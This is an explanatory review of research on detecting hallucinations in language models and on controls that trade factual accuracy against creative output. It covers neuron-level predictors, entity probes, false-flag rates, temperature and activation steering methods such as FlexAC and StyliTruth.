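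The H-Neurons paper concludes that these neurons encode a general tendency to satisfy the user, even when that means saying something untrue. If that interpretation is right, the neurons would be less suitable for distinguishing hallucination from fiction, because they might be just as active during a well-executed story as during a hallucination. In one of the paper's four tests, a model counts as over-compliant if it accepts counterfactual information in its prompt, but a writer of alternative history wants the model to do exactly that.

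### Does the method find the same neurons each time?

If hallucination came from one special set of neurons, the method should find roughly the same set whichever factual questions it used. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested this on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They ran the search separately on trivia, biomedical and web questions, and measured the overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$ as

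$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The table shows the results for Gemma.

| Question sets compared | Neurons found in each | Shared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia and biomedical | 10 and 8 | 4 | 0.29 |
| Trivia and web | 10 and 4 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Biomedical and web | 8 and 4 | 0 | 0 |

Sharing four neurons out of 348,160 is far more than chance would produce, so the sets are related. But no neuron appeared in all three, and the sets were unstable even for one kind of question. Repeating the search on resampled versions of the same data produced sets with an average overlap between 0.45 and 0.69.

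The penalty in the classifier probably explains much of this. If two neurons rise and fall together, the classifier needs only one of them, and a small change in the data can determine which one it keeps. Of the 22 neurons in the table's three sets, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron that the method left out. A classifier trained with a different penalty, which spreads weight across correlated neurons, ranked only three of the 22 near the top.

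Prediction held up much better. The AUROC in Gemma was 0.81 for trivia, 0.97 for biomedical questions and 0.63 for web questions. (The paper describes two of these results as stronger than the original ones, but it compares AUROC with accuracy, which is a different scale.)

The evidence that the neurons affect behaviour is thin. Switching them off lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, but switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it almost as much, to 48.2%. In MedGemma, accuracy on biomedical questions fell by 0.9 points. Switching off "hallucination neurons" may have lowered accuracy by making the models less willing to answer, since the researchers counted refusals as wrong. Cavus and colleagues didn't repeat the tests of false premises and other kinds of compliance, so that part of the original account still depends on Gao and colleagues' experiments.

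A handful of neurons can predict errors on factual questions, but they are a sample from a larger correlated group, not the place where hallucination happens. This is mostly an advantage for building an indicator, since any good sample from the group will work.

Transfer to new subjects is a bigger problem. A classifier that Cavus and colleagues trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.87 on biomedical questions, but one trained on biomedical questions had an AUROC of only 0.63 on trivia. The second classifier still ranked wrong answers slightly above right ones, but at its original cut-off its balanced accuracy, which weights right and wrong answers equally, was 50.2%, about what guessing would achieve. A developer would need labelled answers from each new subject to reset the cut-off.

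Transfer was worse still between more distant tasks. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on six sets of questions using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.78 on the kind of question they were trained on and 0.56 on the others. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains of knowledge. But their domains also differ in the type of task. One involves classifying the sentiment of financial news, another making moral judgements and a third finding security flaws in code, and they counted a wrong answer on any of these as a hallucination. The result may therefore show that an error signal for factual recall doesn't detect bad judgement, which is less surprising. Either way, a detector trained on trivia may not work on a short story.

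### Flagging names and dates during a long answer

A practical indicator must mark particular words in a long answer as the model writes it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built one in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* for entities, their term for names, dates, citations and similar details. They chose entities because each is a definite stretch of text that someone can check, whereas a claim may be spread over a whole sentence.

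The researchers had models write long, detailed answers to thousands of factual prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for every entity in the answers and labelled it as supported or hallucinated. It also labelled an entity as hallucinated when it found too little information to decide, so some obscure but correct details were probably mislabelled. In a test with errors the researchers had planted, Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unaltered entities as hallucinated.

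A probe trained on these labels scores each token from its activations in a late layer. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because often only part of a phrase is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error might be only in the last two digits. A stronger version also adds trained weights to the model itself, which can substantially change what the model writes unless the training penalises such changes.

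The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. The middle columns give the AUROC. The last column gives the share of hallucinated entities in long answers that each method caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities.

| Method | Trivia | Long answers | Caught in long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next token | 0.84 | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 39% |
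| Simple probe | 0.95 | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with added weights | 0.98 | 0.90 | 72% |

Semantic entropy samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Both it and uncertainty about the next token worked fairly well on trivia but much less well on long answers. One likely reason is that longer writing can continue in many equally good ways. Mohsin and colleagues distinguished this from uncertainty about a fact and doubted that models could explicitly tell the two apart, but the probe's results suggest that the activations contain at least some of the information needed.

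In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC on long answers than probes trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they had. Probes trained on long answers were less than 0.05 behind when tested on trivia. The probes also predicted which solutions to maths problems were wrong, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88, although they were trained only on factual text.

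The probes also transferred well between models. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on each of five models and used it to check text generated by the other four. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the probe's own model. When Llama processes a paragraph that Gemma generated, Llama's activations can reflect only how Llama represents a name in the text, and contain no record of Gemma inventing it. The probe therefore seems to work largely by assessing the text, and much less by detecting the moment when a model stops recalling and starts making things up.

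The scores across models fit this interpretation. Probes on larger models did better, and text from larger models was harder to check, perhaps because it includes correct details that smaller models haven't learned.

### How many flags would be wrong?

A detector that catches 70% of invented entities and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones sounds quite good. How useful its flags are depends on how often the model invents things. If a fraction $e$ of the entities are invented, then

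$$\text{share of flags that are wrong} = \frac{0.1\,(1-e)}{0.1\,(1-e) + 0.7\,e}.$$

Suppose a model's answers contain 1,000 entities, 50 of them invented. The detector flags 35 of the invented entities and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so 95 of its 130 flags are wrong. The table compares this with a less reliable model and a more reliable one.

| Invented entities per 1,000 | Invented and flagged | Correct but flagged | Flags that are wrong | Invented share of unflagged entities |
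|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 210 | 70 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 50 | 35 | 95 | 73% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 93% | 0.3% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, but as the model becomes more reliable, a larger share of the detector's flags are wrong. With 50 invented entities, most flags would be right only if the false-positive rate fell below about 3.7%. A stricter cut-off could achieve that, but it would also catch fewer inventions.

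In the middle row, a flagged entity has a 27% chance of being invented, compared with 5% for entities overall and 1.7% for unflagged ones. The flags would still help a fact-checker decide what to look up first, but a reader who took each flag to mean "false" would be wrong most of the time.

The labels used to measure the detector contain errors, so real rates could be better or worse than in this example. Obeso and colleagues also asked for as many specific details as possible to elicit inventions, so ordinary answers may belong lower in the table.

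The researchers also used the probe to stop a model from answering when its score rose too high. On SimpleQA's difficult questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. Stopping it at high scores raised that accuracy, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider the method not yet reliable enough for practical use.

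### What would an indicator tell a reader?

Suppose a user asks for a story set in wartime Lisbon with an invented detective called Marta Quill. Obeso and colleagues' probe was trained on labels that treated every unsupported name as a hallucination. If it behaved the same way on fiction, it would flag Marta Quill and leave Lisbon unmarked. The flag would correctly identify a detective who doesn't exist, but it would be useless as a warning because the user asked for an invented character. If the detective were Sherlock Holmes, a familiarity signal would probably mark the name as well known, although he is fictional too.

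To interpret either signal, a reader needs to know whether the text presents the name as real. The user's request often makes this clear. An assistant could turn the flags off for a fairy tale and on for a biography. Historical fiction is harder because readers will accept an invented detective but may not accept an invented prime minister.

A second internal signal might help with such mixed cases. Liu and colleagues' narrative features could show that a text is written as a story, but they are also active on memoirs and histories, which claim to be true. Removing those features had no consistent effect on hallucination benchmarks, so a storytelling detector probably wouldn't also detect factual errors. The truth probe that still separated true answers from false ones while a model played a wizard is more promising, though it was tested on single questions rather than passages of fiction.

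Even for factual answers, the label should be worded no more strongly than the signal supports. "The model may not recognise this name" would fairly describe a familiarity signal, and "worth checking" would suit the probe's flags, but "made up" would be wrong too often. The lack of a flag doesn't verify a sentence either, because a claim that a scientist joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1946 can be false even though the scientist, the academy and the year are all real. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed to catch false relationships of this kind, although it sometimes does.

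Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a probe's flags would help readers. Readers might check the flagged names and catch more errors, but they might also ignore the flags after a few false alarms or trust the unflagged text too much. To find out, researchers could give people the same answers with the probe's flags, the same number of random flags, or no flags, then count how many errors they catch and how many correct statements they reject. The texts should include some historical fiction, with readers asked to separate the real people and events from the invented ones.

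## Can users be given a control between factual and creative output?

A control would let users change what a model does, perhaps by choosing strict accuracy for a biography and free invention for a fairy tale, whereas an indicator only shows what the model seems to be doing. Sampling temperature, which developers can already adjust, increases originality less than people often assume. Researchers have also steered models' activations towards creativity, but the most thorough attempt made a model's hallucinations more frequent as well as its associations more remote.

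### Temperature

Before sampling, a model turns its score $z_i$ for each possible next token $i$ into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. Values below 1 concentrate the probability on the most likely tokens, and values above 1 spread it more evenly. At zero, the model in practice always picks the most likely token.

Suppose a story begins "The night was", and only three words are possible.

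| Invented data | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| dark (score 2) | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| quiet (score 1) | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| velvet (score 0) | 2% | 9% | 19% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes "velvet" twice as likely, but no temperature can make it more likely than "dark". The formula uses only the scores, so if "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne" had the same three scores after "The capital of Australia is", the same change would lower the chance of a right answer from 67% to 51%. Mohsin and colleagues described this conflict, in which one setting makes stories more varied and facts less reliable.

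*Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether temperature controls creativity. The researchers gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2, and 36 people rated 31 of the stories on five-point scales. The raters judged novelty against the story the model writes when it always picks the most likely token. Novelty rose by 0.31 points per unit of temperature, or only about 0.6 points over the whole range. The stories also became harder to follow, by 0.24 points per unit. Temperature had no clear effect on how typical they were as stories or how well their sentences fitted together.

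That study used one prompt, one model and at most five stories per temperature. Peeperkorn and colleagues also restricted the model to its 50 most likely tokens at each step, which probably kept the stories readable even at a temperature of 2. Without such a tight limit, high temperatures can make text much less readable. In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B respond to 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. At 1.5, about 88% of the tokens came from outside the model's top 200 candidates, so much of the text must have been close to noise.

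Two language models, instructed to penalise incoherence, ranked the creativity of three responses to each of 500 prompts, generated at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. One model ranked the 1.5 response last on 499 prompts, and the other ranked it last on all 500. The rankings for the two lower temperatures were much closer. GPT-4o ranked the 0.8 response first on 293 prompts and the 0.3 response first on 217, counting ties. Three of the researchers also ranked the responses to 150 prompts without knowing the temperatures, and the average ranks they gave to 0.3 and 0.8 were almost identical.

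The effect of temperature also seems to depend on a model's training. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) tested OLMo-7B before instruction tuning. Novelty rose with temperature at first, then fell as quality declined, and the best temperature differed between tasks. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared several versions of OLMo at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. Temperature had an appreciable effect only on the version with supervised fine-tuning, where the similarity score among the model's own stories fell from 99.2 to 76.9.

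A likely reason is that some kinds of later training make a model's probabilities very lopsided. If "dark" has a probability of 99.9% and one other word has the rest, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers "dark" only to 99%. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), the same increase raised the number of categories among 990 brainstormed ideas only from 22 to 23, while 990 ideas from people covered 28. At a temperature of 2, the model's ideas were often garbled.

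Temperature worked better in *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026), where a moderate increase gave more varied molecules without making more of them invalid. With Llama 3 8B, this benefit appeared between 0.25 and 1.0, and above 1.0 the model began to break the task's constraints. Temperature can therefore control variety, within a range that depends on the model and the task, but it is a poor control over whether a model recalls or invents.

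### Modes in chat products

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat let users choose between creative, balanced and precise conversation styles. This was close to the control many users would want, because they could choose a kind of answer without knowing about sampling. But a product mode can combine hidden instructions, a different temperature, web search and even a different model, so a difference between two modes wouldn't show which of these caused it, or that the model had switched to other internal components.

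Developers can often set the temperature through a programming interface, but not for every model. OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-5.6-sol has no temperature setting, according to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. Users who want more unusual ideas from such a model have to ask for them in the prompt, unless the company that makes it provides another control.

### A vector for creativity

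An internal control could change the scores themselves, whereas temperature only rescales them. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues at Intel Labs tried this on Llama 3 8B in *Steering Large Language Models to Evaluate and Amplify Creativity* (2024). They had GPT-4o write a dull version of each of 500 creative-writing prompts. They then calculated a difference-of-means vector from the two sets of prompts, scaled it to a length of 1 and added it at layer 8 with a strength of 3, which they chose by hand. Steering in earlier layers could produce meaningless text, and steering near the last layer had little effect.

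One dull prompt asked about people who follow a Magic Eight Ball's advice after an apocalypse, with nothing significant happening. The unsteered model discussed the idea and asked the user what it meant. The steered model wrote a scene in which a survivor named Arin asks the ball whether his people will find salvation.

The steered response is more of a story, but it isn't necessarily more original. The paired prompts differ in the same way. In one prompt, a space tanker crashes and spills its cargo, while in its dull counterpart the tanker delivers the cargo without incident. The vector may therefore represent dramatic events as much as creativity. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of creativity is closely tied to creative writing and its usual subjects.

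The evaluation was also narrow. Llama models rated nearly all the stories about 7 on a scale from 0 to 9, whether or not the researchers had steered the model that wrote them. Direct comparisons between steered and unsteered texts were more informative. A human annotator and Llama 3 70B picked the steered text as the more creative about equally often, with reported agreement above 70%. Steered text also scored higher along the creativity direction, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had just added that direction to the activations. They didn't test factual accuracy, so it is unknown whether steering reduced it.

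### FlexAC

FlexAC comes closer to a two-way control. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *FlexAC: Towards Flexible Control of Associative Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested the method only on models that take images as well as text. They suspected that hallucination and creativity both come from remote associations, so they used hallucinations to find a direction for creativity.

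For each image, they collected two descriptions. The grounded one was the model's ordinary response. To get the hallucinated one, they blurred the image and asked the model to include imagined objects as if they were real. They compared the activations for the two descriptions in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers. The activations differed most in direction in layers 10–15. Replacing the hallucinated activations with grounded ones in those layers also reduced the difference in later layers the most.

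FlexAC builds its final control from 2,000 images. It selects the 50 whose hallucinated and grounded activations differ most in direction, then averages the hallucinated activations minus the grounded ones to get a vector. It adds this vector at three layers, with a negative strength $\alpha$ for faithful descriptions and a positive one for creative tasks. FlexAC also adjusts the strength for each input, adding less when the activations already point in the vector's direction. The published formula for this adjustment only ranges from 0.5 to about 0.73, so it never turns the addition off. Finally, FlexAC rescales the activation to its original length.

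The researchers measured hallucination with CHAIR, which counts the image descriptions that mention an object not in the image. They measured association by asking the models to list nouns unrelated to an image and calculating how far the nouns were from it in meaning. In a preliminary test with a simple version of the vector, raising $\alpha$ from −1.5 to 1.5 increased the CHAIR score from about 38.8 to 53.6 and the association score from about 83 to 87.9.

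The two measures rose together, as they would if one mechanism produced both hallucination and remote association. The vector may instead control how closely the model follows the image. A model that relies less on a photograph of a ski slope will probably be better at naming unrelated objects and worse at describing the slope, even if it hasn't become more inventive.

The table shows the finished method's results. The first two columns of figures compare each model's normal state with the faithful setting, and the last compares the normal state with the creative setting.

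| Model | Descriptions with an absent object (%) | Objects in the image that the model mentioned (%) | Association score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 40.6 → 19.2 | 71.7 → 62.5 | 84.85 → 86.58 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.8 → 36.6 | 79.7 → 75.0 | 86.89 → 88.49 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 32.6 → 28.6 | 67.0 → 64.7 | 84.54 → 84.76 |

The faithful setting reduced hallucination in all three models, but their descriptions also included fewer of the objects that were present. Qwen-VL's descriptions became about a fifth shorter, which may account for part of its large improvement. The creative setting had a much smaller effect, and almost none in DeepSeek-VL2.

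Yuan and colleagues also tested Qwen-VL on writing tasks based on images, adding task-specific vectors made from GPT-4o's creative responses. A judge preferred the steered writing to the original, most clearly in literary and everyday functional writing. The judge's overall rating for fidelity to the image rose slightly, from 6.10 to 6.25, so more creative writing didn't have to be less faithful. Scores on three general benchmarks stayed close to normal in both settings.

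FlexAC is good evidence that one vector can push a model in either direction, but not that the vector can switch the model between recalling facts and inventing them. Describing an image depends on information in the prompt, and none of these tests shows whether the creative setting would make a model more likely to get the capital of Australia wrong. Using FlexAC also requires access to a model's activations, so ChatGPT users couldn't apply it, although a company could build something similar into its own product.

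### What happens when the push is too strong

Steering can cause hallucination even when the vector is unrelated to invention. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries written by models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. At high strengths, the models first made up facts that suited the direction of steering, and at still higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. A model steered towards positive sentiment might first add good news that wasn't in the article, then write little except cheerful words.

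Sentiment steering produced more of these invented facts than readability steering did, probably because a model can simplify its wording without changing the events, but may not have enough true material for a positive account of a disaster. A creativity control could have the same problem if its vector represents dramatic events, as the one for Llama 3 8B may, because it would then add drama to factual reports as well as to stories.

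In Llama 8B, sentiment changed steadily with steering strength, and the summaries' similarity to human-written ones stayed about the same between −1.5 and 1.5. Most of the serious damage came at strengths above 2, though steering for toxicity caused damage at lower strengths. Larger models were more robust. A slider would therefore need a limited range, which the developer would have to set separately for each model and property.

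### Is steering better than asking?

Users can write "be creative" or "keep strictly to the facts" in the prompt instead of using an internal control. Braun and colleagues found that steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models, but that the two were about equal in larger ones. Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries. Combining the two worked best, partly because it required less steering. In Gemma 12B, for example, the combination changed sentiment as much at a steering strength of 0.5 as steering alone did at about 1.5.

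Prompting may work better because it changes a model's activations more selectively. In *Steer Like the LLM*, researchers compared the activations for the same response with and without an instruction in the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that the instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. An ordinary steering vector pushes every token equally. They therefore trained a replacement whose strength depends on the activation at each token:

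$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(w \cdot h_i + b)\,v$$

The training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $v$ so that the steered activations resemble those produced by a successful prompt. The comparison covered three traits: being evil, flattering the user and hallucinating. The table gives scores out of 100 for how strongly each method produced the traits when its responses were as coherent as those from prompting.

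| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, equal at every token | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, all layers, strength varies by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The simple vectors did far worse than prompts. The token-specific vectors did slightly better than prompts in the Llama models and clearly better in Qwen, while the equal-strength vectors did worse than prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. But varying the strength by token brought no consistent benefit once the researchers had trained vectors for every layer, so something else probably produced most of the gain over simple vectors. The method also still depends on prompting, because it can only learn from instructions that already work.

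A separate benchmark, AxBench, covered 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. Steering with SAE features scored 0.15 out of 2, compared with 0.73 for prompts and 0.87 for the token-specific method. A slider that amplifies the narrative features found by Liu and colleagues might therefore be a weak way to get better stories.

### Separating style from truth

Requests for creative writing often specify a style, and steering a model towards a style can make its answers less accurate. When researchers steered a model towards Shakespearean English and asked which birds can add up numbers as well as humans, it said parrots, magpies and canaries had some ability. *StyliTruth* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem stylization-induced truthfulness collapse.

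They traced it to attention heads that respond to both style and truth. For each head, they calculated the average difference in activation between stylised and ordinary answers, and between true and false ones. The resulting style and truth directions overlapped more in the shared heads than in others, so steering the model towards Shakespeare's style could also make its answers less truthful.

Their method, StyliTruth, first finds up to 64 directions in a head that best capture differences in style. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $V$, multiplying by

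$$P = I - VV^{\top}$$

removes everything that lies along them. The researchers apply $P$ to the truth differences and use what is left to find directions for truth. They can then push towards the style and towards the truth at the same time, without either push directly cancelling the other. The strength varies by token, as in the prompt-imitation method.

The tests ran Qwen1.5-14B-Chat on TruthfulQA questions, which concern common misconceptions, in English and Chinese. In the Chinese test, which imitated the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, 50.0% of StyliTruth's answers were both true and informative, compared with 30.6% for DRESS, an earlier method of steering style. Steering towards style and truth without separating them gave 31.9%, so the separation seems to matter. In the Shakespeare test, StyliTruth scored 38.9% and DRESS 33.3%. The truth scores in the main results are all multiples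 of 1/72, which suggests that each test had only 72 questions. If so, the Shakespeare difference is four answers.

StyliTruth reduced the loss of truthfulness but didn't eliminate it. In the Chinese test, 68.1% of answers were true and informative when the method used no style or truth directions, which should leave the model unsteered. With the style applied, the score was 18 percentage points lower. Shen and colleagues studied the style of answers to factual questions, so their results don't show whether steering a model toward original ideas would reduce truthfulness by a similar amount.

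### Steering three heads

Another way to limit the damage is to steer fewer components. The residual stream carries information about grammar, facts and the prompt as well as style, so adding a vector there could disturb all of them. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the components that introduce a persona into the stream. It studied six personas, including humorous, passionate and evil ones, and found that three heads in one layer contributed strongly to all of them (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B).

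The researchers compared the two places to steer by averaging the highest trait scores each reached while coherence stayed at 80 out of 100 or above. When they made Qwen more humorous, steering the residual stream after the MLP layer scored 17.8 and steering the three heads scored 60.7. They tested strengthening and weakening each of the six personas, and steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama.

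Larger models may not have such a compact set. In Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Izawa and colleagues found similar heads spread over several layers. They also tested personas rather than creative writing. A humorous persona might help with a comic story, but it wouldn't necessarily make the plot more original.

### Do traits change more easily than facts?

The same experiments suggest that steering can change a model's manner with little effect on its factual knowledge. Steering the residual stream changed scores on the MMLU exam by at most 0.5% for every persona except the hallucinating one. Scores stayed steady even when the steering was strong enough to make the model's longer responses incoherent. Switching off the style heads in Qwen also weakened the personas without lowering MMLU scores, while switching off random heads didn't weaken them.

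This is only half of a double dissociation, because the researchers didn't switch off components for factual recall to see whether the personas remained. MMLU is also multiple-choice, so a steered model has far fewer chances to make a mistake than in a long answer. The invented facts in the steered summaries show that a model can write something false even when the correct information is in the text it is summarizing. A stable MMLU score therefore doesn't guarantee that a steered model will write an accurate article.

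Steering seems even less able to supply facts that a model can't otherwise recall. When Hong and colleagues steered four models towards memory, accuracy on PopQA rose by no more than 2.2 points. Setting a slider to factual output might make a model more cautious or keep it closer to a source, but it probably won't help the model supply a birthplace it never learned. A direct test would compare how much steering the same model needs to adopt a new trait and to change its answer to a factual question, but none of these studies did this.

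### What a usable control would need

Moving a control a little should change the output a little. Of the requirements for a control, this one has the best evidence that it can be met. Sentiment in summaries changed steadily with the strength of steering, and both of FlexAC's measures rose as its strength increased. The evidence is much weaker for the creativity of whole stories, because Olson's team reported results at only one strength, and temperature produced only a small rise in novelty.

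The control should also behave similarly whether the user asks for a ghost story or a poem about tax law. None of the creativity controls has been shown to do this. FlexAC needed extra vectors for particular creative tasks and different layers for each model. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark, compared five steering methods on two models for reducing bias, reducing hallucination and changing how the models handled harmful requests. Success and side effects both depended on the combination of method, model and target behaviour, and a poor combination could severely affect behaviours that the researchers weren't trying to change.

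Users would also need to know how much accuracy they were giving up, and researchers have measured this loss only in part. FlexAC's experiments measured mentions of absent objects in image descriptions, and StyliTruth's measured misconceptions in stylised answers. Neither measured recall of ordinary facts at each setting of a creativity control. Without that information, a company that labelled one end of a slider "creative" couldn't honestly label the other end "accurate".

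The hardest requirement for such a control is that it work better than a prompt. *CreativityNeuro*'s activation steering beat prompting on lists of unrelated words, and trained vectors sometimes beat prompts at producing personas. But neither result shows that steering leads to better stories than a well-written prompt. Prompts also require fewer resources, work on closed models and let users specify exactly what should be invented and what should stay true. For example, a user can ask for a made-up detective in a historically accurate Lisbon, but can't specify that combination with a single slider between fact and fiction.
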